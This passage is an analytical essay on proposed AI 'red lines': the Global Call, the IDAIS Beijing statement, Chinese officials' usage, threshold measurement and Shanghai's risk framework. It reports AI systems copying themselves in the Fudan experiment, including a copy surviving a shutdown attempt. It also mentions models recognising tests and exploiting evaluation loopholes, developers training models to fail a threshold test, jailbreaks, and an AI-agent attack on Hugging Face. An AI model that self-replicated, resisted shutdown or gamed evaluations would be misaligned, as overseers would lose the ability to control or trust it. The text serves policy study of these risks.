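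Like the replication line, most of these bans allow exceptions. Society can approve mass actions through democratic processes or individual consent, human operators can authorise changes to infrastructure rules, and some risky research can go ahead under strict supervision if it is crucial to developing AI further. The authors admit that "critical decisions" and "non-beneficial" technologies still need proper definitions.

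The paper calls for limits on "related actors" as well as on AI systems, but it has no separate list of red lines for people. One slide in Zeng's *From Safety Redlines to Live in Harmony with AGI*, which cites the paper, separates "AI Redlines" from "Human Redlines" and includes the rule "No Giving Up of Meaningful and Sufficient Human Control". Only people can give up human control, so the rule must be meant for them. It would also cover the engineer who approves everything without reading it, because he has plainly given up meaningful control, even though the replication red line seems to permit what he does.

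### What the Global Call asks for

The Global Call for AI Red Lines is only a few paragraphs long and names no particular red line. It sets the end-of-2026 deadline and asks governments to make sure the lines are "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms". The Nobel Peace Prize laureate Maria Ressa announced it at the United Nations on 22 September 2025. Its organisers were the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), The Future Society, and a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley.

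More than 200 prominent people and 70 organisations had signed the Global Call at its launch. The campaign's French-language page, *Appel mondial à établir des lignes rouges pour l'IA*, later gave totals of more than 300 people and more than 90 organisations. The Chinese signatories include Andrew Yao and Xue Lan, who had both signed the Beijing statement, as well as Yi Zeng and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of Baidu. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and the AI developer Z.ai signed as organisations. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are not on the list of organisations, although senior people from all three signed as individuals.

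The organisers chose broad wording to attract more support. In an online discussion, *Global call for AI red lines signed by Nobel laureates*, one of them said they had hesitated over whether to mention human extinction. They decided not to centre the appeal on it because most of the heads of state and organisations would then have refused to sign. They were probably right, but the broad wording also makes it hard to tell which dangers each signatory has in mind.

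The website suggests possible red lines but leaves the choice to scientists and diplomats. It defines AI red lines as prohibitions on uses or behaviours that are too dangerous to permit "under any circumstances". Several of its examples do not meet that definition. It would ban systems that self-replicate "without explicit human authorization" and weapons that kill "without meaningful human control", which would permit both activities in some circumstances. Russell and his colleagues similarly propose that AI must not physically attack people, except possibly in authorised military operations that comply with the laws of war. These exceptions may be reasonable, but someone has to decide when they apply, just as someone in Shanghai has to decide whether tourism is "moderate".

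### Uses and behaviours

Supporters of the Call distinguish between unacceptable *uses* of AI and unacceptable *behaviours* by AI systems. The OECD article uses surveillance as an example. A ban on use forbids people from monitoring public spaces with AI, even if their system is capable of it, while a behavioural red line requires the developer to build a system that will not do such monitoring at all. If a user asks an AI agent to track the neighbours' movements for security reasons, the agent must refuse, even if the user tries a "jailbreak", a prompt designed to get around its safeguards.

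The distinction affects when the authorities step in. Russell and his colleagues expect governments to enforce bans on use mostly by punishing people afterwards, as with most laws on human conduct. For bans on AI behaviour, they propose checks before release, such as licences, certification and a "safety case" (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular purpose). Penalties could follow if the checks fail. The argument from irreversible harm therefore supports behavioural red lines most directly. It is much weaker for acts like impersonation, which can cause great distress but usually leave a victim and a culprit whom a court can deal with.

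The same event can break both kinds of rule. If someone asks a model for help with a biological weapon and gets it, the person has misused the model and the model has failed to refuse. The website lists weapons of mass destruction under behaviours, along with mass fraud attacks that novices could carry out with AI. In both cases, though, a person would usually start the process. This overlap may be useful because it gives authorities two chances to prevent the harm.

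A behavioural red line is also, in effect, a rule for developers, because an AI system can't obey a law in the way a driver can and somebody has to make it comply. The Beijing statement obscures this a little by being worded in terms of what "no AI system" should do. The website's proposal to prohibit the "development and deployment" of systems that can replicate without authorisation is clearer, since a company can decide not to develop or deploy a system.

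### Can developers prove compliance?

The main objection to these bans is that developers may be unable to meet the burden of proof. The OECD article asks whether the makers of current large language models can show that their systems will not cross a given red line, and it concludes that "probably they cannot". It gives these reasons:

- Nobody can reliably trace why such a model produces a particular output, so a developer has no good basis for a precise guarantee.
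- The models learn by imitating huge amounts of human text, and people do many things that an AI system should not. A better analysis might simply confirm that the model *will* cross the line.
- Attackers search hard for prompts that defeat a model's safeguards. A model that behaves well in 99.99 per cent of ordinary conversations can still fail when someone sets out to make it fail.

If regulators insisted on proof, they would probably have to withdraw systems that the campaign itself says hundreds of millions of people already rely on. A critic could reasonably say that requiring proof amounts to banning modern AI.

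The article accepts that developers may have to abandon current designs. It argues that the required level of safety should depend on what humanity needs, not on what developers can achieve. Nuclear regulators set an extremely low permitted probability of failure, and an operator who does not know how to build a plant that safe is not allowed to run one. On this view, AI developers who cannot make a convincing safety case should start again and invest in designs that people can verify.

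This is a good answer to the claim that the standard is unfair. If a failure could end human control, developers' difficulty with safety is no reason to accept the risk. The reply is less persuasive about what governments will do. Nuclear operators can estimate the risk of a meltdown from known physics and the failure rates of pumps and valves, but AI developers have no comparable method. A government that adopted the rule would have to give up valuable products at once in return for protection against a danger that many voters doubt.

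The objection applies less to the Beijing statement because it accepts "rigorous empirical evaluations" as an alternative to mathematical proof. Testing can't show that a model will never copy itself, but a regulator might decide that ten thousand refusals in testing were enough. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, defend the feasibility of regulation on different grounds. They argue that governments can constrain the *process* of developing and deploying frontier AI in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. An auditor can check whether a company ran the required tests much more easily than whether its model will always behave safely, though a company could follow every step and still release a dangerous model.

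### The end-of-2026 goal

At the start of December 2026, governments had not reached the agreement that the Global Call asked for. Under the timetable on the campaign's website, states might endorse some initial red lines at the AI summit in India in February 2026, and UN talks in Geneva in July could produce a clearer list. By the end of the year, the General Assembly could invite negotiations, or a group of willing countries could launch them. Treaty talks would therefore only just be starting when the deadline for an enforceable agreement arrived. The French version of the appeal asks for a "political" agreement, which a joint declaration might satisfy, but it also demands enforcement.

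The summit in India produced the Delhi Declaration, which 88 countries supported, including the United States and China. Capital's *Inteligența artificială, reglementată mai strict* (2026) reports that disagreements over the wording delayed the closing by a day. Twelve states at first refused to sign but agreed after the drafters made clear that the guidelines were voluntary.

A more demanding text followed on 21 September, when the leaders of Finland and Norway launched "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" with the support of 22 political leaders. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) lists its main requests as mandatory testing before release, independent evaluation, and talks on a possible UN institution that would bring governments together when AI systems cross defined capability thresholds. Crossing a threshold would trigger a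 meeting but would not prohibit anything. The text is not binding, and the United States, China, Britain and France did not sign it. InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026) adds that the organisers chose not to ask for a pause or slowdown. The leaders did cite a recent attack by uncontrolled AI agents on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, which comes close to what the Beijing statement's red line on cyberattacks was meant to rule out.

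The next day, a year after the Global Call launched, Donald Trump told the General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). US opposition is probably the biggest obstacle to the campaign's goal. Countries can sign a treaty without the United States, as they did with landmines, but it would not bind the US government, which has authority over OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

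Companies have been willing to sign a milder text, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), which President Emmanuel Macron announced on 9 November. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that seven companies signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, and that they promised to disclose known risks and build in ways to interrupt their models. The second promise resembles one of the Global Call's examples, a ban on systems that nobody can immediately shut down after losing control of them. But the communiqué sets no timetable or penalties, and Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) reports that CeSIA, one of the Global Call's organisers, complained that the text is too weak. Macron himself went further, saying he wanted to ban uses of AI that put children at risk, according to Journal du Net's *Emmanuel Macron appelle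 à interdire l'IA présentant un risque pour les enfants* (2026).

The campaign can point to some agreement among experts. It held six workshops in five countries within six months, and reports that the same six areas came up "independently" at every one:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of control
- offensive cyber capabilities
- lethal autonomous weapons
- mass manipulation
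- children's safety

The workshops were not very independent of one another, since the same campaign convened them all and had published its own examples. Even if experts agree on a list of dangers, governments may not. In *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN*, Goldberg observes sharp disagreement among governments over what makes AI dangerous, particularly between richer and poorer countries. This counts against the website's claim that red lines are feasible because they represent the lowest common denominator among states.

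States can move slowly even on a single, well-known item from the list, such as autonomous weapons. On 21 November, a UN conference in Geneva extended its talks on these weapons until 2028 without committing to binding rules. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that activists blamed military powers such as Russia and the United States for blocking stronger language. The physicist Max Tegmark, who signed the Global Call, complained that states had settled for a fourteenth year of talks.

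Two days later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). His deadline falls almost eleven months after the Global Call's. He asked for shared evaluation, more openness about serious incidents and independent oversight, but did not propose a list of prohibitions. Guterres leaves office at the end of 2026, so his successor will have to pursue the request.

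## How Chinese officials and advisers use "red lines" for AI

Chinese officials also talk about red lines for AI when they discuss their own country's laws, often without catastrophic risks in mind. On 9 November 2025 Li Mingzheng, a vice-minister of justice, told a World Internet Conference forum in Wuzhen on the rule of law online that China would "precisely set legal red lines and high lines" for AI. Jiang Chenglong (2025) reported the remark in *Officials call for legal 'red lines' to guide AI growth*, published by the state-run China Daily.

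In Jiang's account, Li names no act that the red lines would forbid, so the best clue is what the other speakers discussed. Yang Jianwen, deputy director of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, mentioned gaps in data security, biased algorithms and deepfakes, and wanted stronger enforcement against illegal uses of AI. Beijing's chief prosecutor, Zhu Yapin, listed the AI offences that the city's prosecutors concentrate on. These included cases in which people had deleted AI training data or stolen data from AI companies' cloud servers, and Beijing's first criminal case of copyright infringement with a generative model.

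In all of the prosecutor's examples, a person breaks the law and a court can deal with it afterwards. An AI system that copies itself without approval, the first item on the IDAIS list, is a different kind of problem. If Li meant offences like the prosecutor's examples, his red lines would be ordinary criminal law and regulation. He would be using the term mainly to signal that the government was serious, as Wang thought the Central Committee had done for the environment.

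The meaning of "high line" is less obvious, and China Daily's English report neither explains it nor gives the Chinese. The literal equivalent is 高线 (*gāoxiàn*), a high standard that people should aim for, as opposed to the 底线 that they must not fall below. On that reading, Li wanted the law to set both a minimum and an ideal. But Chinese officials also pair 红线 with 高压线 (*gāoyāxiàn*), a high-voltage line, meaning a rule that people are punished for breaking. If Li used that term, "high line" is a mistranslation and Li was stating a prohibition twice. This second reading fits the word "legal" better, since laws mostly forbid things and leave ideals to codes of ethics, but it's hard to choose between the two without the Chinese text.

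### Jobs and applications

Ji reports in *Job fears, security risks spark call for Chinese government 'red lines'* that government advisers applied the term to jobs and data security at the Boao Forum for Asia, an annual conference in Hainan province. Jiang Xiaojuan, a former deputy secretary-general of the State Council, worried about companies that use AI only to cut labour costs. She said applications that "simply replace human labour", without improving services or helping the environment, needed careful scrutiny. She did not want the market alone to decide, and thought the government had to step in when a technology did extreme harm to people.

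A hospital whose software reads scans more accurately than its doctors would pass Jiang's test, even if it then needed fewer doctors. A call centre that replaces its staff with a chatbot of the same quality would have more trouble passing. The case is harder to judge if the call centre passes its savings on to customers, who then get the same service at a lower price. Her wording does not count that as an improvement, although many economists would.

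Jiang asked for scrutiny, which falls well short of a ban, and she does not use the words "red line" in the remarks that Ji quotes. Xue Lan, the dean of Tsinghua University's Schwarzman College, was more explicit and suggested drawing clear red lines for AI *applications*. In the Global Call's terms, these are limits on what people use AI for. A rule about replacing workers would almost have to limit use, because the same chatbot might put people out of work in one company and help them in another.

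### The rules already in force

China already regulates AI largely by application. In *全球人工智能治理趋势* (Trends in Global AI Governance, 2026), Yao Xu and colleagues at Fudan University describe separate Chinese rules or guidelines for recommendation algorithms, synthetic media, generative AI, services that interact in a human-like way, and AI agents. Version 2.0 of the government's AI Safety Governance Framework also revises the general principles, the risk classification and the technical measures for addressing those risks.

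The rules for generative AI set strict limits without labelling them red lines. In March 2025 the Cyberspace Administration released security standards that took effect that November. Alex Colville, a researcher at the China Media Project, explains that the standards require developers to guard against 31 "main safety and security risks" (主要安全风险). First on the list are violations of "core socialist values", which include undermining national unity and endangering national security. Other risks are closer to international standards.

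A company must work through the list before releasing a chatbot. It filters its training data and builds a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, updated monthly, to check that the chatbot's answers are "safe". It then files the model with the Cyberspace Administration, and can legally launch it only once the agency is satisfied that it meets the standards. Sample questions sold as a supplement to the standards treat advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power.

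This is an administrative red line, though it isn't called one, because the state sets a rule and enforces it through tests and a permit. It is also a limit on behaviour, because the developer has to build a system that will not give certain answers, whoever asks. Russell and his colleagues want to check AI systems before release for much the same reason. Chinese regulators already have the kind of procedure these scientists propose, but designed it to control what a chatbot says. Two thousand questions can show fairly well whether a chatbot avoids a political subject, but they were not designed to show whether an AI agent would try to copy itself onto another computer.

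Colville tested the limits by asking three Chinese models, in English, to recommend exchange programmes that preserve Uyghur culture. The models from Zhipu and DeepSeek recommended none and instead praised the government's protection of ethnic cultures. Alibaba's model suggested some, along with government-sponsored initiatives. This was only one question to three models, but the results fit the sample questions, which list Uyghur cultural preservation under "undermining national unity". Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, kept its model within Beijing's political red lines and is also the developer that signed the Global Call, which endorses international red lines for AI.

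The two kinds of limit are easy to confuse because the Chinese word 安全 (*ānquán*) means both "safety" and "security". When 17 Chinese companies signed a pledge on 人工智能安全 in December 2024, the English version called it "AI safety and security". Some Western researchers saw the pledge as evidence that Chinese developers shared their concern about catastrophic risks. Colville replies that ten of the signatories also contributed to the 2025 standards, which put political security first. The companies may well care about both, but readers can't tell from the word 安全 which danger they meant.

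### What leaders say about loss of control

Premier Li Qiang was the most senior Chinese politician to ask for an AI red line. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2024, two months before the scientists met in Beijing, he said that AI should serve human progress, so its development needed "a red line that must not be crossed", according to The Hindu's *China premier says 'red line' needed in AI development*. Caixin's *China Premier Says Humans Must Control Machines in AI Development* (2024) adds that he also insisted there that humans must control machines and not the other way round. He also said that AI should benefit the great majority of people and not just a small group. His red line might have referred to human control or equally to this sharing of benefits. Neither report says what would count as crossing it.

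Xi Jinping was more explicit about the danger in his speech to the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. He called on countries to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control" and to keep AI under human control at all times. Extracts from the speech appear in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that warns of human extinction from AI. In these extracts, Xi speaks of strengthening "the line of security" but does not call loss of control a red line.

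The Chinese phrase translated as "line of security" was probably 安全防线 (*ānquán fángxiàn*), a security line of defence. Li Qiang used that expression at the Wuzhen conference in November 2026. According to UDN's *李強提AI治理「反對數位鐵幕」* (2026), he said that the faster technology advances, the more firmly countries must build this defence to prevent technology from running out of control or being abused. The Standard's *Premier Li urges 'people-centric' AI at Wuzhen summit amid tech breakthroughs* (2026) reports that he again asked countries to keep humans in control of intelligent machines. Neither report mentions a red line, but both only summarise the speech.

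The choice of metaphor may matter, because a red line marks something nobody may do, whereas a line of defence is something the state builds against a danger and can keep reinforcing. Xi's line of defence consists of laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Emergency response is useful only if people can still act once something has gone wrong, and supporters of the Global Call doubt that they could after a permanent loss of control. Xi's list does include prevention, so he does not necessarily disagree with them. But he described a system for managing a risk, and the quoted passages do not identify any kind of AI that developers must never build.

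Li Meng, a former vice-minister of science and technology, came closer to doing so at the China Development Forum in Beijing in March 2026. The China Development Research Foundation's *Symposium on AI Governance* (2026) covers the session, and the foundation's Chinese summary gives his position as 坚决杜绝人工智能形成脱离人类掌控的能力 ("absolutely prevent AI from developing the ability to escape human control"). Like the IDAIS lines on replication and cyberattacks, this rules out an ability, but the summary doesn't call it a 红线 or a 底线.

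A November 2024 agreement between Xi and Biden also shows that an important ban need not be called a red line. Meeting in Peru, they agreed that AI should not have control of nuclear weapons, which is about as clear a prohibition on AI as Xi has publicly accepted. Beijing published its four red lines after the same meeting, and none of them concerned AI, probably because the four were demands on Washington, while the nuclear promise also bound China.

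### Red lines for survival

Yao and colleagues do use 红线 for loss of control. Their report, prepared for a forum at the same conference that Xi addressed, recommends uncrossable red lines where human survival and strategic stability are at stake, and flexibility on innovation and economic growth. They call the stricter half of this policy 底线治理 (bottom-line governance). Under it, countries would jointly define "intolerable" risks:

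- a systemic loss of control over highly autonomous systems
- misjudgements by autonomous weapons
- AI attacks on critical infrastructure, especially space systems, power grids and finance

Here, 底线 refers to the general aim of maintaining a minimum of safety, and 红线 refers to the particular limits that would achieve it.

This list overlaps with the Beijing scientists' bans on cyberattacks and on AI that escapes human control, but Yao and colleagues expect clear red lines, better tracing of incidents and rules on liability to act as a deterrent. Deterrence could work on a government considering an attack on a power grid, because it could expect others to identify it and retaliate. It would do less to prevent an accidental loss of control, because nobody intends one.

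They are also wary of nominal human control. They write that in many weapons systems that supposedly keep a person in charge, the person merely gives formal approval and has little chance to intervene. The IDAIS statement's red line on replication has the same weakness.

The Fudan report puts jobs and privacy in the flexible category, where each country can follow its own social preferences. This does not contradict the advisers at Boao, because the report is about which rules countries should share, and the Boao discussion was about what the Chinese government should do at home. Beijing could consistently forbid some kinds of automation in China and oppose any treaty on the subject.

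### Xue Lan in both settings

Xue Lan has supported red lines in both senses. He asked for limits on applications at Boao, and he signed the IDAIS statement and the Global Call. He also attended the Beijing meeting as a governance expert, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, an account by the research organisation FAR.AI.

He is well placed to carry ideas between the two groups. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes him as an important outside adviser to the State Council and an influential figure in the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of existing institutions that represents China abroad on AI safety and advises the government. Andrew Yao and Fu Ying, who also signed the IDAIS statement, are prominent in the association too. Its leaders say the government supports it, which Carnegie finds credible, although the exact relationship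 is unclear.

Xue does not use "red line" only for the worst dangers, and he does not always use it when he discusses them. In a July 2026 interview with *People's Daily*, translated by Pekingnology (2026), he called loss of control the most worrying of the three main kinds of AI risk, ahead of misuse and disruption to society. He said that humanity must keep ultimate control of AI systems and must never delegate value judgements to them. He also said that AI continuously improving itself without engineers was a stage "that must be avoided". This closely resembles the IDAIS ban on autonomous improvement, but "red line" does not appear in the translation.

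His remarks at the China Development Forum suggest why he might want limits that can change. He discussed AI agents, which carry out complex tasks by themselves, and cited a check that found security problems in 36.8 per cent of 3,984 add-on "skills" for an agent called OpenClaw. He argued that regulators should pay more attention to what agents do than to the content they produce, and should move from static controls to "dynamic boundary management" (动态边界管理). He wanted developers to restrict an agent's permissions and monitor it throughout a task, so that people could step in and later trace what it had done. For example, an agent that books train tickets might have access to a calendar but not to a bank account, and its user could widen that access later. Such a boundary is meant to be adjusted, so it is more like the permit rules for ecological zones than an absolute ban.

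### How far the quotations go

Chinese speakers use "red line" as loosely for AI as they do for other subjects. Li Mingzheng's legal red lines and Xue's limits on applications seem to be matters of domestic regulation, but the Fudan list concerns human survival, and the premier's remark could cover almost anything. These speakers and the scientists mostly agree that governments should draw the lines. The speakers at Wuzhen and Boao expected the Chinese government to do it, while Yao and colleagues want states to do it together, with the United Nations as the main forum. The IDAIS signatories also rely on governments, though they put the burden of proof on developers.

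A few remarks are weak evidence about Chinese usage in general, particularly since journalists often supplied the English. At Boao, "red lines" is Ji's paraphrase of Xue's suggestion. The Wuzhen headline attributes the call to "officials", but Li Mingzheng is the only one the article quotes using the phrase. MIRI looked for encouraging Chinese statements for its memo but didn't include Premier Li's Davos remark, so we can't infer from the memo how rarely leaders use the term.

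Researchers could collect the full Chinese texts of officials' speeches on AI, mark every passage that rules something out completely, and count how many of those passages use 红线, 底线 or neither. This would be more informative than counting headlines that contain "red line", which would make the problem worse by missing prohibitions like Li Meng's.

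## Whether an AI red line can be measured

If a government prohibits certain AI behaviour, someone has to be able to tell when a system has broken the rule. One approach is to turn each red line into a test with a pass mark. Similarly, companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI promise "clear and measurable thresholds" for each systemic risk they identify, according to the text reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025). CFG's *Establishing AI risk thresholds* argues that advanced AI needs strict thresholds because governments should treat it like other high-risk technologies.

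With a pass mark, a company knows in advance what it has to achieve, and a regulator can reject a model without arguing about anyone's intentions. A pass mark could also let countries compare results. At a seminar in Beijing in July 2026, Pan Jianfeng, chief scientist of the Chinese security company 360 Group, called for a single international system of AI benchmarks and mutual recognition, according to Global Times' *Emerging risks, 'backdoor' incident point to necessity of fairer, inclusive AI*.

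The main argument against a numerical limit is that it encourages developers to go right up to it. Suppose a regulator bans any model that succeeds in more than 20 per cent of 32 simulated cyberattacks. A model that completes six scores just under 19 per cent and passes, while one that completes seven scores just under 22 per cent and fails. The two are about equally dangerous, but the developer of the second has a strong reason to make it fail one more attack. The easiest way might be to train the model to fail that attack without changing its other abilities. Cities can similarly satisfy the farmland rule by replacing good fields with poor ones.

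A regulator that thinks real danger starts at 20 per cent can leave a safety margin by setting the limit at 10. Developers will then work up to 10, but a mistake in the test will do less harm. Such margins have no standard size. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that AI companies' own safety frameworks differ in the buffers they leave between test results and thresholds, in how they define the thresholds and in how often they test.

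Another objection is that no list of tests can be complete. The *PRISM Risk Signal Framework* (2026) points out that a rule against, say, giving instructions for making an illegal drug has to cover every dangerous product, every wording and every context. Regulators would keep discovering dangerous outputs after models had produced them and adding rules for them. The paper proposes drawing red lines around the patterns of reasoning that produce such outputs instead. That would shorten the list, but a regulator would then have to measure how a model reasons, which is harder than reading its answers.

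### Why land is easier

Land can be measured in a standard unit, using maps and satellite images. Two surveyors who measure the same field should get nearly the same result, and a ministry can add up the figures from every county. The field also doesn't change when someone measures it.

The IDAIS statement refers to "unduly" increasing one's power, but power has no agreed unit. One AI system might rent ten extra servers, another might gain access to a company's email, and a third might persuade a minister to change a policy. Nobody has a scale for ranking these gains or adding them up. A regulator could count only computing power, but it would then miss gains such as influence over a minister. The regulator would also have to decide how much power is too much.

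AI behaviour is also less stable than farmland, because it changes with the wording of a request and the tools a system can use. Tse, Galeev and colleagues warn in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) that leading models increasingly tell tests apart from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) notes that AI safety frameworks also have to prepare for capabilities that have not yet emerged.

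Some behaviour is much easier to define than power seeking. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an article on the OECD's website, says that self-replication "might be more amenable" to a clear technical definition because it involves identifiable actions and outcomes. A tester can check whether a second working system exists at the end of a test.

The article suggests defining a red line with two boundaries, one around behaviour that is definitely acceptable and one around behaviour that definitely isn't. Experts then study cases in the grey area between them until little ambiguity is left. For replication, making a backup copy on an engineer's orders is clearly acceptable, and a system copying itself unasked onto a stranger's computer is clearly unacceptable. In a harder case, a user tells an agent to make sure a service never goes down, and the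 agent starts a second copy of itself. The user approved the goal but never mentioned copying. Regulators could settle this case with one sentence in a rule. For power seeking, the article suggests that a list of special cases might clarify the definition, but the list would probably keep growing, as the PRISM paper predicts for other case-by-case rules.

Even for a well-defined behaviour such as self-copying, one success shows that a system is capable of it, but repeated failures leave some doubt. If a model fails to copy itself in 10,000 independent tests, its true success rate could still, at 95 per cent confidence, be as high as about 3 in 10,000, or 300 copies in a million attempts. This estimate also assumes that the tests resemble real use, which is doubtful if attackers are searching for ways to make the model copy itself or if the model can recognise a test.

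### Red lines as levels of risk

In his Seoul speech on precaution, Concordia AI's chief executive, Brian Tse, described red lines as "risks that may be intolerable to the international community". In the transcript that Concordia AI published, he builds a plan on this definition:

1. Countries agree on concrete red lines. Tse suggested starting from existing texts, including the five lines of the Beijing statement.
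2. An international network of testers looks continuously for early signs that a model is approaching one of them, wherever in the world its developer is based.
3. If a model crosses a risk threshold, agreed responses follow, such as more safety research, assurances and human oversight "until proven safe".

Unlike the Global Call's outright prohibitions, Tse's red lines are levels of risk, and his response lets a developer continue once it has shown that the system is safe. This makes testing more useful, because a warning can lead to something short of a ban. But somebody has to decide how much risk is intolerable. METR (2025), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, noted no consensus on what counts as an "acceptable level" of risk when it compared company safety policies.

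In *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024), Chinese researchers proposed the name "yellow line" for Tse's early signs, which a model would reach before the red line. Models below the yellow line would need only basic testing, and those above it would need stricter safety measures. The paper presents this as an extension of the scaling policies that American companies such as Anthropic already had, so the idea draws at least as much on these companies' policies as on Chinese land planning.

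In July 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI included red and yellow lines in their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which they offered as a model for developers. Tse and colleagues adopt the same lines in their framework for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. They define red lines as "unacceptable outcomes" and yellow lines as early-warning indicators for stepping up safety and security measures. Version 2.0 of the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, published a year after the first, sets red lines for cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, large-scale manipulation, and loss of control.

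### Biological risk as an example

For biology, the 2025 framework sets a red line at "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents", according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). Testers give the model published sets of questions such as WMDP-Bio, which covers hazardous biological knowledge, and LAB-Bench, which covers practical research tasks. What happens next depends on where they place the model:

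- Below the yellow line, it is in a green zone and the developer can release it with standard precautions.
- As it approaches the yellow line, the developer has to add protective measures and oversight before going further.
- If it crosses the red line, the framework can restrict its further development or its release.

A model that scores 80 per cent on WMDP-Bio can answer most of the test's questions about dangerous biology. The red line is about "lowering barriers", which means helping a beginner get closer to a weapon, and the score does not measure that. To measure it, researchers would have to give comparable beginners a harmless laboratory task, let half of them use the model and compare how far the two groups got. The question sets work better as a yellow line, since a high score is a good reason to run the more expensive experiment.

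Open-weight models are harder to measure because users can retrain them. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to measure the most dangerous version that a well-resourced user could make, and to treat an open model as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one. They would have the developer suspend the release if the model crosses a red line. A developer that discovers the problem after release can't recall the model, so only users and hosting sites can limit the damage.

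The paper proposes placing a threshold by considering where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it can do, and how well society could withstand the harm. A model crosses the threshold when the first three together "outpace" what society can absorb. The paper sets no pass mark. It recommends a "holistic judgment" and rejects a separate test for each factor.

On this view, the same model can be acceptable in one country and unacceptable in another. One country might be better protected, for instance, because it requires DNA manufacturers to check their orders for dangerous sequences. This is a sensible description of risk but an awkward rule for open-weight models, because people in both countries can download the same file. A cautious developer would have to set the threshold for the least protected country the model could reach, which could be almost anywhere.

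The framework also compares each new model with what people can already get elsewhere. If a model adds nothing to existing tools, its extra risk is small. But Tse and colleagues warn that small increases can build up over successive releases, even if each looks acceptable. If every release were 5 per cent more dangerous than the last, ten releases would raise the danger by 63 per cent. A regulator who looked only at the latest step would never see a reason to stop. A fixed threshold such as the farmland floor addresses this problem, though it is easier to game.

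### What the Shanghai tests found

The laboratory published its first results in July 2025, in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*. It tested models in seven risk areas and found that none crossed a red line. No model crossed even the yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research, but most were in the yellow zone for persuasion and manipulation. None of the five IDAIS lines deals directly with persuasion, though a persuasive model might count as gaining undue influence.

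In February 2026, Liu, Yu and colleagues updated the work in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, testing 13 models from Chinese and American developers. Newer reasoning models were much more persuasive than earlier ones. On cybersecurity puzzles, the models quickly solved easy and medium tasks but consistently failed those that needed long planning or complicated analysis of unfamiliar software. They often succeeded at the first attempt or not at all, because they were poor at correcting their mistakes.

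These cyber results are probably already out of date. The evaluation covered only models available by the end of January 2026, and AI agents attacked Hugging Face later that year. A farmland survey also goes out of date once a city builds on a field, but the next survey can use the same method, while AI testers have to keep making their tests harder. Liu and colleagues added 17 scenarios to their main test of autonomous attacks, for a total of 32 simulated environments, so scores on the new version can't be compared directly with scores on the old one.

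### The Fudan replication test

In December 2024 four computer scientists at Fudan University in Shanghai announced that AI had already crossed a red line. In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024) tested two AI systems, one built on Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and the other on Alibaba's 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. The Llama system copied itself in five of ten trials and the Qwen system in nine of ten. Neither system refused the task in any trial.

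The paper counts a trial as a success if the system, without human interference, produces a separate system that does the same things and keeps running. This definition is testable, and it excludes near misses, such as trials in which the Llama system set up a dummy in place of a working model. Ten trials are too few to estimate the rates precisely. On a standard calculation, the true rate could be anywhere from about 19 to 81 per cent for Llama and from about 56 to nearly 100 per cent for Qwen. But if the line concerns what a system is *able* to do, one genuine success is enough to show that the system has crossed it.

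Some disputed that such a laboratory result crossed the line. BGR's *AI can now replicate itself* (2025) pointed out that the models "followed orders" and did not copy themselves of their own accord. The models also relied on software tools that the researchers had supplied, and no other scientists had yet reviewed the paper. Pan and colleagues had anticipated part of this criticism, arguing that a safety test should look for the most a system can do and that a malicious user could give the same orders. In a further experiment, they arranged for a system to receive the instruction to copy itself when someone tried to shut it down, and a working copy survived.

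The IDAIS line on replication requires both approval and help from a person, which leaves room for dispute about whether the Fudan systems crossed it. The systems had no help, but the researchers had approved the replication by telling them to do it. Pan and colleagues define the red line by the absence of human assistance and leave approval out. If the IDAIS line is a rule about conduct, the systems arguably did nothing forbidden, but if it is a rule about ability, it can be argued that the order makes no difference because the skill is the same whoever gives it.

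The second reading, that the line forbids the ability alone, is closer to the text, but it would mean the line already forbids publicly downloadable software that nobody can recall. According to the paper, millions of developers use the two models, and both are weaker than the leading commercial ones. Regulators would have to accept that the ban came too late for these models or rewrite it to forbid only something more dangerous, such as copying that the original model's owner can't stop.

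The experiment tested a fairly easy version of that danger. The systems had access to their own files and enough hardware to run a second copy, and a copy on a researcher's own machine is easy to switch off. Other researchers have proposed a harder version, in which a system has to earn money and obtain computing power before it can replicate. Pan and colleagues left this to future work.

### Replication tests since 2024

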